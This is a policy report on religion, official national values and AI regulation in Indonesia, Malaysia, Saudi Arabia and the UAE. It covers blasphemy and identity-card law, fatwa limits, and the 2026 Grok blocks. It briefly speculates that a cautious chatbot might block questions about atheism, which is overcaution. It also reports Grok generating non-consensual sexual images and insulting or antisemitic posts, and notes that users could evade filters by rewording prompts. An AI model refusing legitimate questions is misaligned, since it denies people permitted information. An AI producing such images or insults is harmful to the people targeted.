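The courts and religious bodies with the most authority over official values seem to have had little part in writing the AI rules. Communications, science and data agencies wrote them, and there is little sign that they consulted religious minorities. The AI rules promise most people equal treatment, but other laws give fewer rights to people who do not share the official values. An Indonesian identity card, for example, can now list an indigenous faith but not "no religion".

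### Who has the authority?

| | Who interprets the values | What they can do | Role in AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Constitutional Court | Strike down statutes | None reported |
| | BPIP | Recommend changes to laws and policies | None reported |
| | Religion ministry | Administer religious affairs; help issue warnings to "deviant" groups | None reported |
| Malaysia | Civil courts | Interpret the constitution; set limits on fatwas | None reported |
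| | State fatwa committees and sharia courts | Make and apply rulings for Muslims | None reported |
| | JAKIM | Coordinate Islamic policy | Working on a separate sharia framework for AI |
| Saudi Arabia | Council of Senior Scholars; courts | Issue fatwas; decide cases under sharia | None reported |
| | Media regulator | License and penalise media | None reported |
| UAE | Fatwa council | Issue official fatwas | None reported |
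| | National Media Authority | Enforce the media standards | Applies the standards to AI images |

Badan Pembinaan Ideologi Pancasila (BPIP) promotes Pancasila but cannot settle what it means. The agency says that between 2020 and 2024 it sent ministries and local governments recommendations on 199 regulations and policies that it considered out of line with Pancasila. It could review an AI regulation in the same way, but the communications ministry could ignore its recommendations.

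The interpretation of Indonesia's Constitutional Court is binding, but the court reviews only statutes. The AI ethics draft is a presidential regulation, and challenges to such regulations go to the Supreme Court, which checks them against statutes. The Constitutional Court would therefore be more likely to rule on Pancasila and AI if parliament passed the AI bill proposed for 2027.

In Malaysia, religious officials are working on AI separately from the digital ministry. On 9 September 2025 the religious affairs minister urged religious authorities to write sharia-compliant guidelines for AI and warned of content that could distort Islamic teachings (Bernama's *Religious Authorities Urged To Draft Shariah Guidelines For AI Use*, 2025). Four days later JAKIM exchanged a letter of intent with Zetrix AI, the company behind the NurAI chatbot, to create a sharia-compliant framework for AI (The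 Star's *Jakim collaborating with Zetrix AI to create world's first Shariah-compliant AI framework*, 2025). The letter doesn't bind other developers, but the framework, if JAKIM finishes it, may cover "Islamic boundaries" in more detail than the science ministry's guidelines do.

The Saudi king appoints the Council of Senior Scholars, and a 2010 royal order reserves public fatwas for its members. Under SDAIA's ethics principles, developers should respect cultural values, but the principles do not direct them to the council for advice. The UAE also has an official fatwa council, but the National Media Authority matters more for AI-generated content because it decides what breaks the media standards.

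### Indonesia's six religions and the 2017 ruling

For decades Indonesia recognised six religions: Islam, Protestantism, Catholicism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Confucianism. Followers of indigenous faiths had to leave the religion line on their identity cards blank. On 7 November 2017 the Constitutional Court found this discriminatory, as The Jakarta Post's *Constitutional Court rules indigenous faiths acknowledged by state* (2017) reported.

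Citizens can now register as followers of a "belief" (*kepercayaan*), which the court called different from a religion but equal to it. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's native faiths and religions* (2017) cites a government figure for 2016 of at least 12 million followers in about 1,200 groups. The exact number is unknown, partly because the old cards did not record these faiths.

The equality is incomplete, because a Hindu's identity card names the religion while all indigenous faiths share one label. *The legal journey of indigenous belief systems in Indonesia* (Wahyudi and Hassanah) describes a persistent gap between what the constitution guarantees these believers and how civil administration treats them.

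The title of Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia Ruling Lifts Blasphemy Prosecution Threat to Religious Minorities* (2017) overstates the ruling's effect. The case was about identity cards, and the court left the 1965 blasphemy law in place.

Software could easily repeat the old problem. If a hospital's AI system offered patients only the six religions, a follower of Sunda Wiwitan, an indigenous faith of western Java, would have to give a false answer or no answer. The draft ethics regulation includes accessibility and non-discrimination as a value, which would give the hospital a reason to add a seventh option.

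### The new blasphemy provisions

Indonesia's new criminal code took effect on 2 January 2026 (Verfassungsblog, *Constitutional Disobedience by Statute*, 2026). Its chapter on religion replaces Article 156a of the old code, which set a prison term of up to five years for hostility towards a religion, or for abusing or defaming it.

Article 300 of the new code drops the words for abuse and defamation. It punishes public acts of hostility, statements of hatred or hostility, and incitement to hostility, violence or discrimination. The maximum prison term is three years. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, the drafters probably took the language of incitement from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the covenant protects people, while Article 300 also protects religions and beliefs themselves. Indonesia's national commission on violence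 against women and a coalition of civil society groups unsuccessfully asked legislators to remove that protection.

Under Article 302, anyone who publicly incites another person to have no religion faces up to two years in prison or a fine. According to the official explanation, people may convert from one religion or belief to another. Anyone who uses violence or threats to make someone leave or change a religion faces up to four years in prison.

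Critics disagree about whether the new code is worse than the old one. EU SEE, a network that monitors conditions for civil society, writes that Articles 300–305 expand the blasphemy offences. Indonesia at Melbourne describes Article 300 as weaker than the article it replaced, and the wording mostly supports this. The offence of encouraging unbelief also existed in the old code, where Article 156a covered people who meant to turn others away from religion and set a longer maximum sentence.

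The 1965 blasphemy law is the larger problem for minority Muslims. The new code repeals only Article 4 of that law, so the authorities can still act against teachings that "deviate" from an established religion. In 2008 the religion minister, the home minister and the attorney general used the law to order the Ahmadiyya, a minority Muslim movement, to stop spreading its teachings. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, so a general promise to respect Islam does not protect them from officials who disagree.

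A developer would find it hard to apply these provisions to a chatbot. Suppose a student asks for the best arguments for atheism. A private answer is probably not public incitement, and describing an argument differs from urging someone to accept it. If the student posts the answer with the message "leave your religion", the student is a more obvious defendant than the developer. A cautious company might still block the question, which would prevent other students from using the chatbot to learn about these arguments.

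### Indonesians without a religion

Indonesia does not criminalize unbelief itself, but the German broadcaster DW reports that non-believers think the laws are enforced selectively. In 2012 a court sentenced Alexander Aan, a civil servant, to 30 months in prison after he shared atheist content on Facebook.

In 2024 Raymond Kamil and Indra Syahputra, two Indonesian citizens without a religion, asked the Constitutional Court for the right to have "no religion" on their identity cards, the right to marry without a religious basis, and exemptions from religious education. The court rejected these requests on 3 January 2025. It reasoned that Indonesia has a "godly constitution", that people may freely choose a religion or belief, and that a limit on the freedom to have neither is proportionate (Indonesia's Constitutional Court, 2025).

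The petitioners also challenged Article 302's ban on inciting unbelief. The court declared that challenge inadmissible, possibly because the new code was not yet in force.

Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruling *Putusan Nomor 146/PUU-XXII/2024* (2025) shows that a preamble can affect people's rights. The court relied partly on the preamble's references to God as evidence that the constitution is godly. The judgment itself opens with the formula "For the sake of justice based on belief in the one and only God" (in Indonesian). A judge could similarly use the same phrase at the start of an AI regulation as evidence.

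Humanesia, an Indonesian humanist group, objected to the ruling at the UN Human Rights Council in March 2025, according to Humanists International's *Humanists condemn Indonesian court ruling on non-religious rights at United Nations* (2025). By September, another petition was before the court. Kartika (2025), in *Petitioner Argues Religion Status in ID Card Poses Risks*, reports that the lawyer for the new petition had also represented Kamil and Syahputra.

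The identity card rule also affects official statistics on religion. Kamil and Syahputra had left Islam, but the registry could not record them as having no religion, so the statistics probably count some non-believers as Muslims or Christians. A company that used these statistics to decide whose views its training data should represent would find no non-believers in them.

### Malaysia's sharia rules apply only to Muslims

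Malaysian states may make Islamic law only for "persons professing the religion of Islam". A Buddhist in Selangor therefore does not have to follow the state's fatwas, but a Muslim who disagrees with them does.

The Federal Court considered these limits in a case about Sisters in Islam, a women's rights group that operates through a company called SIS Forum. In 2014 Selangor's fatwa committee declared that the company and anyone with liberal or religiously pluralist beliefs were "deviant". In the same fatwa, the committee allowed the seizure of publications with such ideas and told the federal communications regulator to block social media that contravened Islamic teachings.

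On 19 June 2025 the judges ruled for the company by three to one. Federal Court of Malaysia's *SIS Forum (M) & Anor v Jawatankuasa Fatwa Negeri Selangor & Ors* (2025) sets out the majority's reasons:

- A company cannot profess a religion, so the fatwa could not apply to SIS Forum.
- A state fatwa committee cannot give orders to a federal regulator.
- The power to seize publications went beyond the subjects on which a state may make Islamic law.

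*Malaysian Federal Court Held that a Fatwa Cannot Declare a Company ‘Deviant’* (See, 2025) adds that civil courts can review whether a fatwa is constitutional, even though they may not take over matters that belong to the sharia courts.

The same reasoning should protect AI companies. Selangor could not declare the maker of a chatbot deviant or order the federal regulator to block its website. The company's Muslim employees and users in Selangor would have less protection, because the judges left the fatwa in force for individuals. The judges also declined to decide whether liberalism is contrary to Islam, because they considered that a question for religious authorities.

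The dissenting judge, Abu Bakar Jais, argued that the court should look at the people behind the company, who were Muslims. Selangor's Islamic council agreed. According to The Sun Malaysia, it warned that groups could use companies to spread deviant teachings and escape enforcement. The majority's approach is easier to apply to AI, since a large developer may have thousands of shareholders of different faiths.

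USCIRF (2026), a US government commission on religious freedom, describes bans, raids and arrests affecting Muslims in groups that authorities consider deviant or liberal, as well as prosecutions for insulting Islam. Malaysian Muslims also face difficulty leaving the religion. In 2007 the Federal Court held that Lina Joy, a woman who had become a Christian, needed confirmation from the religious authorities before the registry would remove "Islam" from her identity card. An atheist from a Muslim family is in much the same position, though one from a Chinese Buddhist family generally is not.

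Some non-Muslims worry that the separation will weaken. Global Voices' *Malaysia’s Mufti Bill sparks debate on religious plurality and accountability* (2024) covered a bill for the federal territories, which include Kuala Lumpur. Supporters said it would make Islamic law more uniform. Critics feared that it would make fatwas binding in all courts and so affect non-Muslims too. The 2025 ruling would give critics a strong argument against extending fatwas to non-Muslims.

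### Saudi Arabia, the UAE and foreign residents

Of the four main countries, Saudi Arabia gives the fewest rights to people who do not share the official faith. Non-Muslims may not worship in public, and apostasy from Islam can carry the death penalty. In 2014 the interior ministry defined calls for atheism as terrorism. The same year a court in Jeddah sentenced Raif Badawi, who ran a liberal website, to ten years in prison and 1,000 lashes for insulting Islam online.

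Shia Muslims, roughly a tenth of Saudi citizens, share the state's formal religion but not its interpretation of it. Shia judges decide some family and inheritance cases in the Eastern Province, while Sunni judges run the rest of the system. A chatbot that gave only the Council of Senior Scholars' view on prayer would state official doctrine correctly but give many Shia users the wrong instructions for their own practice.

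The UAE allows more public worship and licenses churches and Hindu temples. Its 2023 law against discrimination, hatred and extremism makes it a crime to insult religions, including online, but defines religions as Islam, Christianity and Judaism. A prosecutor might therefore have trouble using this offence against an AI-generated cartoon that mocked a Hindu god, though the cartoon could still bring a fine under the media standards, which also cover other beliefs.

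The UAE law punishes expression, not private unbelief. An atheist in Dubai does not break it by staying away from worship, but might by joking about God in public. Foreigners risk more, because a conviction can also lead to deportation and the loss of their job and home. Most residents are foreigners, so many users of Emirati chatbots have good reason to be careful about what they post.

### Is Pancasila an overlapping consensus?

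The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how a society could be both stable and just when its citizens had incompatible religions and philosophies, and answered that they could accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Christian might support equal rights because God created everyone, and an atheist because suffering is bad whoever experiences it.

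In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, people support shared principles because they think the principles are right. He distinguished this from a truce, which each side would abandon if it became strong enough to win. The principles also cannot depend on any one view of the purpose of life, because people with other views would then have no reason of their own to accept them.

#### The case for a consensus

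Badan Pembinaan Ideologi Pancasila calls Pancasila a national consensus that supports Indonesia's diversity. Several of Pancasila's principles fit Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus well. A Muslim can support social justice because of the duty to give alms, a Catholic because of the church's social teaching, and a non-believer because of a belief in equality.

Even belief in God is open to interpretation. Muslims can understand it as strict monotheism, and Balinese Hindus as one divine reality with many forms. Verfassungsblog's *Godly Constitution and Divine Enlightenment* (2025) notes that Indonesia's constitution mentions neither Islam nor sharia, although most Indonesians are Muslim. According to the article, the state draws on values common to all recognised religions, including local faiths.

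The 2017 ruling is the best evidence for this view. The court extended official standing to people outside the six religions without asking them to adopt one. The consensus may therefore be able to grow beyond the original list of religions.

#### The case against

Kamil and Syahputra could accept four of the five principles for their own reasons, but they could not sincerely accept the first, belief in God. In Rawls's terms, whether God exists is a question that a political consensus should leave open.

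A consensus should be able to include citizens like the two petitioners, who were not trying to impose atheism on anyone. They wanted an accurate entry on their cards, an exemption from religious classes for one petitioner's child, and the possibility of a non-religious marriage. Defenders could reply that every consensus excludes someone. Rawls did not expect agreement from people who reject fair cooperation with others, but the petitioners were not rejecting it.

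The court's other rulings also support the critics' argument. In 2010 it upheld the blasphemy law and made religious values a standard for judging whether laws are constitutional. In the 2025 case it described human rights in Indonesia as neither liberal nor universal, according to Verfassungsblog. On 2 February 2026 it rejected another challenge to the marriage law, following three earlier rulings, including the one against Kamil and Syahputra (Indonesia's Constitutional Court's *Ban on Interfaith Marriages in Marriage Law Ruled Constitutional* (2026)). The marriage rulings affect believers too. A Muslim and a Christian who both accept Pancasila may still be unable to marry each other unless one converts.

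Verfassungsblog warns that the court could go further and strike down laws for conflicting with the shared values of the recognised religions. Four judges supported such a test in a 2017 dissent, when petitioners asked the court to criminalise gay sex and sex outside marriage. Under that test, someone could challenge a future AI law for allowing adults to use romantic chatbots. The 2025 judgment requires all laws to be in harmony with Pancasila, especially belief in God, but does not establish the full test.

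As the court interprets it, Pancasila is therefore closer to a consensus among believers than to an overlapping consensus among citizens. The other four principles could still be part of an overlapping consensus. It is harder to know whether believers support Pancasila because they think it is right or merely as a truce. The same BPIP plan cites national human rights commission data showing more than 400 cases of intolerance a year from 2020 to 2024. These cases suggest that some people don't accept equal treatment of other faiths, but they are little evidence of what most people think.

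Malaysia's Rukun Negara has a similar problem with unbelief, but SIS Forum won its case because the constitution limits state power, not because of the Rukun Negara. Such a limit may be more useful to a minority than a shared value, since an official cannot easily reinterpret the limit as a reason to intervene.

### What the AI texts promise minorities

The AI texts are usually more favorable to people who do not share the official values than court rulings are. The main texts of all four countries oppose discrimination, and all except the UAE's charter specifically mention religion or belief. None makes an exception for atheists or minority Muslims.

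A promise in soft law cannot override a statute. An Indonesian government chatbot that helped people apply for identity cards could treat an atheist politely but could not offer "no religion" as an option. A Saudi company could test its hiring software for bias against Shia applicants, but the ethics principles would not give a rejected applicant a way to sue.

The Malaysian AI bill might offer more. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, its list of harms includes unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty in the constitution, and those liberties should include freedom of religion. If a school's AI system automatically enrolled Hindu pupils in Islamic classes, their parents could report it as an AI incident. The bill would be less useful to Muslims who object to a valid fatwa, because it covers only unlawful deprivation and the restriction on them would be lawful.

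### Were religious minorities consulted?

Indonesia's AI roadmap task force included officials, experts, companies, academics and civil society. *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil* (Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana, 2025) reports that three digital rights groups, EngageMedia, ICT Watch and SAFEnet, took part in four of the task force's seven working groups, including the one on ethics. The paper's contributors include journalists, lawyers and an arts council, but no religious organisation. The contributor list does not cover everyone the ministry consulted, and minorities could also respond to the public consultation in August 2025.

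In their civil society paper, Pamungkas and colleagues have separate headings for risks to disabled people, journalism, women and gender minorities, and children, among others, but none specifically for religious minorities. They do connect Pancasila's second principle to human dignity and ask developers to put the most marginalised people at the centre of design. Ahmadis and followers of indigenous faiths would have a good claim to be included in that group, but the paper does not name them there.

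Guidance from Malaysia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation recognises that cultural requirements for AI may vary, "especially in Malaysia". The foreword to the country's 2024 guidelines thanks ministries, a technology university, industry, professional bodies and civil society organisations, but it names no religious organisation, so readers cannot tell from it who contributed the page on Islam.

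The National AI Office later set up seven working groups with 170 experts from government, business, academia and civil society, according to The Sun Malaysia. Religious groups could be among the civil society members, but they are not a separate category. The national council that represents Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Sikhs and Taoists would be an obvious organisation to consult. It could tell officials, for example, whether a filter on the word "Allah" would make a Malay-language chatbot useless for Bible study.

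Saudi Arabia opened its ethics principles and its draft Responsible AI Policy to public comment. But non-Muslim residents have no legally recognised churches or temples that could respond for them, so they would have to comment as individuals or through an employer. In the UAE, licensed churches and temples could speak for at least some foreign residents, though there are no reports that the government asked them about its AI charter.

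## When have governments made AI companies change or withdraw a product?

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children. Malaysia restored access after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks, once X, the social network that includes Grok, had tightened its controls or promised to. Both governments relied on general rules for online content, not on their AI ethics texts. A Turkish court also used general law when it blocked some of Grok's posts in July 2025, partly for insulting religious values.

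### How the blocks unfolded

Users of X could ask Grok in a public reply to edit a photograph to undress the person in it. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January (Mediana, 2026, *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?*). Most of the targets were young women and children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 apparently made with Grok.

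| Date (2026) | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | – | Regulator sends X and xAI a first notice |
| 7 January | Ministry threatens to block Grok and X | X replies |
| 8–9 January | – | Second notice and second reply |
| 10 January | Ministry blocks Grok | – |
| 11 January | – | Regulator orders a block |
| 16 January | – | Regulator issues further guidance |
| 21 January | – | Minister and regulator meet X |
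| 23 January | – | Regulator lifts the block |
| 26 January | Grok still blocked | – |
| 1 February | Ministry announces conditional restoration | – |

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) demanded technical and moderation safeguards that would stop Grok from producing illegal images. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report images. According to *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026), the regulator rejected this because it did not address risks from the tool's design. Reporting can get an image removed, but only after someone has made it and perhaps shared it.

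Indonesia's communication ministry sought similar changes. On 7 January, its director general for digital supervision, Alexander Sabar, called for stronger moderation, measures to prevent sexual deepfakes, and faster handling of complaints, ANTARA reported. Three days later, the ministry cut off access and summoned X for an explanation.

The Indonesian block did not work well at first. When the newspaper Kompas tried Grok on the morning of 12 January, the chatbot still answered questions, though only paying subscribers could freely create and edit images (Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*). Blocking one feature of a social network without affecting the rest is hard, and some users complained that X's direct messages had stopped working.

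### What X changed

Before the blocks, X limited one way of editing photographs to paying subscribers, but the Indonesian parliament's research service noted that other users could still press an "Edit image" button or use Grok's separate app (DPR RI, 2026). By mid-January, X had also disabled several prompts that produced indecent images. The Star's *No safety fix, no Grok, Fahmi tells X* (2026) reported that MCMC found this insufficient. Fahmi Fadzil, Malaysia's communications minister, said the block would end only when Grok could no longer produce harmful images or video.

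At the meeting on 21 January, X told Malaysian officials that it had tightened Grok's image and video features so that nobody could use them to create or edit pornographic content. MCMC then reviewed X's documents and verified that several of the measures were working, according to Malay Mail. MCMC lifted the block on 23 January, subject to continued monitoring.

X gave Indonesia its assurances in a letter that described stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. ANTARA quotes Sabar as calling the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would keep checking the measures and could block Grok again.

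Malaysia's version is better evidence that the product had changed, because the regulator checked before restoring access. Neither government's announcement gave a failure rate, so outsiders could not tell how many attempts still succeeded. Siti Salina Saidin, a researcher at Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, warned that experienced users could get around the new limits by rewording their prompts or combining several tools (The Sun Malaysia's *Govt reviews X licensing after Grok misuse* (2026)).

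It is also hard to know how much the two governments' blocks contributed to the change. In the same weeks, French authorities said they would investigate, the British regulator contacted X, India's government wrote to the company, and American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. X might have changed Grok without any block in Southeast Asia. The blocks clearly did make access to Grok in the two countries depend on the change.

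### The powers Indonesia used

The Indonesian ministry acted under Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which covers private companies that run websites, apps and other online services. Article 9 requires them to make sure their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. The word "facilitate" fits image generators well because the company provides a tool that makes images at users' request.

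Indonesia prohibits material that breaks its laws and material that causes public unrest or disturbs public order. The Grok images fell into the first category. Sabar cited Article 172 of the new criminal code, which defines pornography, and Article 407, which punishes it with six months to ten years in prison. A chatbot that insulted a religion could fall into either category, so the ministry could presumably block it in the same way.

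Blocking Grok also let the ministry avoid deciding who was responsible for its output, which a criminal court would have to do. Wahyudi Djafar, an Indonesian digital policy specialist, asked whether Grok, X, or the person who typed the request was most responsible under the country's law. Elon Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

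The same regulation requires companies to register with the ministry, which can block those that do not. In July 2022 the ministry briefly blocked PayPal and the games shop Steam for not registering. By December 2025, 3,805 private operators had registered. The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reported that the ministry had also sent 61 warning letters to unregistered companies, most of which then registered, including OpenAI.

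Registration gives officials a company they can contact and threaten, which matters when the developer is abroad, but it does not change how ChatGPT answers. X was already registered, and Sabar cited its registration when he described the company's duty to cooperate.

The ministry routinely blocks online material. In 2025 it blocked about 2.7 million items of "negative content", of which 76 percent concerned online gambling. Officials therefore had a legal basis, a technical system and plenty of experience with blocking before anyone complained about Grok.

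### The powers Malaysia used

MCMC's notices to X and xAI cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which bans obscene, indecent, false, menacing or offensive communications sent with a harmful purpose, such as to annoy or harass someone. X's answers did not satisfy MCMC, so it told internet providers to restrict Grok's website and app, but not the rest of X. Such orders are usually based on Section 263, which requires licensed network companies to help prevent offences.

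Malaysian internet providers carried out the block, so it did not require xAI's cooperation. The act also applies to people and companies abroad if their content affects Malaysia, as Fahmi has pointed out (Newswav's *Govt’s website blocks target illegal content, not media organisations, says Fahmi*). In practice, a block is much quicker than suing a company in another country. Fahmi said on 13 January that the regulator was also considering legal action, but X regained access ten days later without a reported court case.

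Malaysia had a newer law that looked better suited to the problem, the Online Safety Act 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026, ten days before the block. It requires licensed platforms to reduce the risk of harmful content, protect children and publish safety plans, and those that fail can face a penalty of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.5 million). Platforms must also acknowledge a user's report within an hour and immediately hide reported child sexual abuse material while they investigate (Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026)).

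But the licensing rules applied only to social media and messaging services with at least 8 million users in Malaysia, and X had reported fewer. X was therefore not subject to the platform duties of a law that was partly a response to deepfakes, even though it was at the centre of the country's best-known deepfake case. Fahmi told parliament that the government would review the threshold. He called the case a hybrid because X is a social network and Grok is an AI application (Bernama's *Social Media Licence* (2026)).

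#### Could the same powers protect religion?

Sinar Project's *Laws cited for Internet Censorship in Malaysia*, an older review of blocked sites, found that officials had used Section 233 to block not only pornography but also LGBT sites and the religious discussion site Patheos. Officials blocked two other sites, linked to the Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir, under state sharia laws. Those two blocks affected everyone in Malaysia, including non-Muslims, to whom the sharia laws do not apply.

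On 6 February 2026, two weeks after Grok returned, the Federal Court made Section 233 easier to use by restoring the words "offensive" and "annoy", which a lower court had struck out in a case brought by the activist Heidy Quah. The judges held that the section targets communications that free speech does not protect (The Star's *Federal Court restores ‘offensive’ and ‘annoy’ in CMA, says not unconstitutional* (2026)). Malay Mail reported that, under the ruling, free speech does not cover remarks that could provoke racial or religious disharmony.

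A user who posted a chatbot's joke about the Prophet to annoy Muslims would therefore have a weak defence. The developer's position is less certain, because the section requires intent. MCMC avoided this problem with Grok by demanding safeguards against content that might break the law, without first proving that X or xAI had committed an offence. It could make the same demand about blasphemy.

### Did official values play any part?

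Indonesian officials spoke mostly about rights. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' safety. Her ministry said manipulating personal photographs was more than a moral concern, because victims lose control over their own image. In the reported statements, officials do not cite Pancasila as a reason for the block.

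They do not cite the 2023 circular on AI ethics either, although it would have been relevant. Budiman, in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, reads the circular as requiring companies to keep their AI systems consistent with law, social values and the public interest. Alia Yofira Karunian, a researcher quoted in the DPR RI brief, concluded that the case showed how weak Indonesia's AI governance was, because its only AI rules were advisory.

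Some people outside the ministry did appeal to values. Syamsu Rizal, a member of the parliamentary committee on communications, said that digital sovereignty and the moral protection of citizens mattered more than a foreign platform that ignored the rules. Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads an AI degree programme at the University of Indonesia, told Kompas that such misuse did not fit Indonesian culture and ethics.

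Malaysia's government cited its official values when it justified the block to parliament. On 22 January Fahmi said the action was in line with the Communications and Multimedia Act, the Online Safety Act and the principles of the Rukun Negara (The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026)). But the block had begun 11 days earlier, and the notices to the company had relied on Section 233. X did not have to show that Grok followed Rukun Negara principles such as respect for the King or belief in God.

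Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, argues that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had the tools to impose their blocks quickly because they all had experience blocking pornography and gambling. Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation, since other religious societies faced the same images and did not act as aggressively. The mainly Catholic Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January and treated the images as a cybercrime.

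This argument is convincing about the speed of the response, but less so about a sharp division between safety and morality, because Indonesia's criminal code defines pornography partly by whether it violates moral norms. A religious society may have stricter content laws to begin with, which its regulators can enforce without mentioning religion.

The Grok images are a poor test of official values because people with different values can all object to a fake nude picture of a child. A Muslim minister, a Catholic minister and a secular British regulator all did. Testing whether Pancasila or the Rukun Negara makes a difference would require a case that divides people by their values, such as a chatbot that argues against religion.

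### Turkey's order against Grok

A case in Turkey comes closer to that test. On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot gave vulgar answers about political and religious figures. The city's chief prosecutor said the answers insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic (Bianet, a Turkish news site).

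Reports disagree on how much of Grok the Turkish court blocked. Bianet called the order a nationwide ban on the chatbot. The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), a Reuters report, said the order covered only some content. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) said it covered about 50 posts and found that Grok was still accessible in Turkey. The narrower account is probably right, since Reuters described Indonesia as the first country to deny access to Grok when it blocked the chatbot six months later (Nangoy, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, 2026).

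As in Southeast Asia, the Turkish authorities did not need an AI law to act against Grok. The complaint relied on Law 5651, Turkey's general internet law, and on a threat to public order, according to People Matters' *Turkish court blocks Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok*. Prosecutors also opened an investigation under criminal laws against insulting state figures and religious beliefs, which carry sentences of up to four years (Stockholm Center for Freedom).

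| | Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Turkey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Sexual images made without consent | Insults to the president, Atatürk and religious values |
| Who acted | Ministry; regulator | Court, after a prosecutor's investigation |
| What they blocked | The chatbot | About 50 posts |
| Condition for ending the block | Safeguards in the product | None reported |

Religion was only one of the three grounds in Turkey, and the other two concerned the state, so the order alone does not show whether insults to the Prophet would have been enough. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia both give Islam official standing, yet the clearest order against AI output on religious grounds came from Turkey, whose constitution makes it secular. To restrict AI output on these grounds, a government needs a law against insulting religious values, which it can have without an official religion.

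The order's effect on the product is uncertain. xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had taken action to ban hate speech. But in the same week, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, which caused an outcry in many countries, so xAI had strong reasons to change the model even without the Ankara court's order.

The Turkish court could identify particular posts because Grok replies in public on X. Listing 50 offensive answers from a chatbot whose conversations are private would have been much harder. Regulators who want to control private answers have to act against the whole service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, or test it before launch, as China does through its filing system.

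### Other interventions

Blocking is the harshest of several options. Singapore's ministry told parliament on 3 February 2026 that its regulator was "engaging X" over the Grok images (MDDI (2026)). The UAE's regulator has mainly warned people who post AI images rather than developers.

Governments have also used other general laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. Italy had no AI statute at the time. The sequence was much the same as with Grok, with an order under existing law followed by a loss of access and then changes to the product.

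In November 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, asked Anthropic for details of a reported effort to influence voters, a political matter rather than a religious one. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026) reported that the regulator would review the information before deciding whether to take legal action.

Public cases do not show every effect of official values or content law on AI products. A regulator can phone a company and ask it to block certain answers without either side announcing it. A developer can also filter out jokes about the Prophet before launch to avoid trouble, which would not produce a court order or a news report.

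### Is content law the real constraint?

One explanation for these cases is that content law constrains developers, who can largely ignore AI ethics texts. The other is that the ethics texts are too new for regulators to have used them, and that regulators will do so later.

The dates count against the second explanation, at least for the texts already published. Indonesia's AI circular was two years old when the country blocked Grok, and Malaysia's guidelines had been out for nearly 16 months. Malaysian officials referred to the Online Safety Act within three weeks of it taking effect, so novelty did not put them off. The more basic problem was that neither the circular nor the guidelines gave anyone the power to block a service or fine a company.

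The second explanation fits the pending laws better. Indonesia's ethics regulation was unsigned and Malaysia's bill had not reached parliament, so officials could not have used either. But the Indonesian draft contains no express penalties. If another chatbot produced sexual deepfakes after the president signed the draft, the ministry would probably still rely on Regulation 5 of 2020, because that regulation contains the blocking power. The ethics regulation might help earlier by making the company assess the risk before launch.

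Whether a rule can be enforced seems to matter more than how old it is or whether it mentions AI. China's generative AI rules, for example, were new in 2023, but officials used them from the start through the filing system.

These cases are few, and the blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines were responses to the same images. Those blocks and the Turkish order all concerned one chatbot, made by a company with a reputation for loose moderation and used on a social network where its output was often public. The cases show that a government can act against an AI product within days under laws written before chatbots were common. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether a more cautious company such as Google would face the same treatment over a single offensive answer about religion.

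Malaysia may offer a better test if its AI bill passes, because officials could then choose between using the new law and ordering a block under the 1998 act. The two routes may be hard to tell apart, though, because the bill counts breaches of any written law as harms. An order under the bill to stop a chatbot from insulting Islam could therefore still depend on content law.

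## Do official values shape the AI models themselves?

Local values have clearly shaped at least one state-backed model. Developers in Qatar trained Fanar to favor answers that fit Arab social norms and built a separate system for its answers about Islam. When reviewers compared an early version with general-purpose models, fewer of Fanar's answers went against those norms. But the best American models score about as well as Fanar on religious knowledge. In Indonesia, a local model matches people's choices in moral dilemmas only slightly better than the Google model it is based on.

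### Who builds and pays for the models

Governments pay for the main Gulf models, while private companies are behind the best-known ones in Indonesia and Malaysia.

| Model | Developer | Backer |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | SDAIA, then HUMAIN | The state, through SDAIA and its sovereign wealth fund |
| Fanar (Qatar) | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Communications ministry |
| Falcon Arabic (UAE) | Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government |
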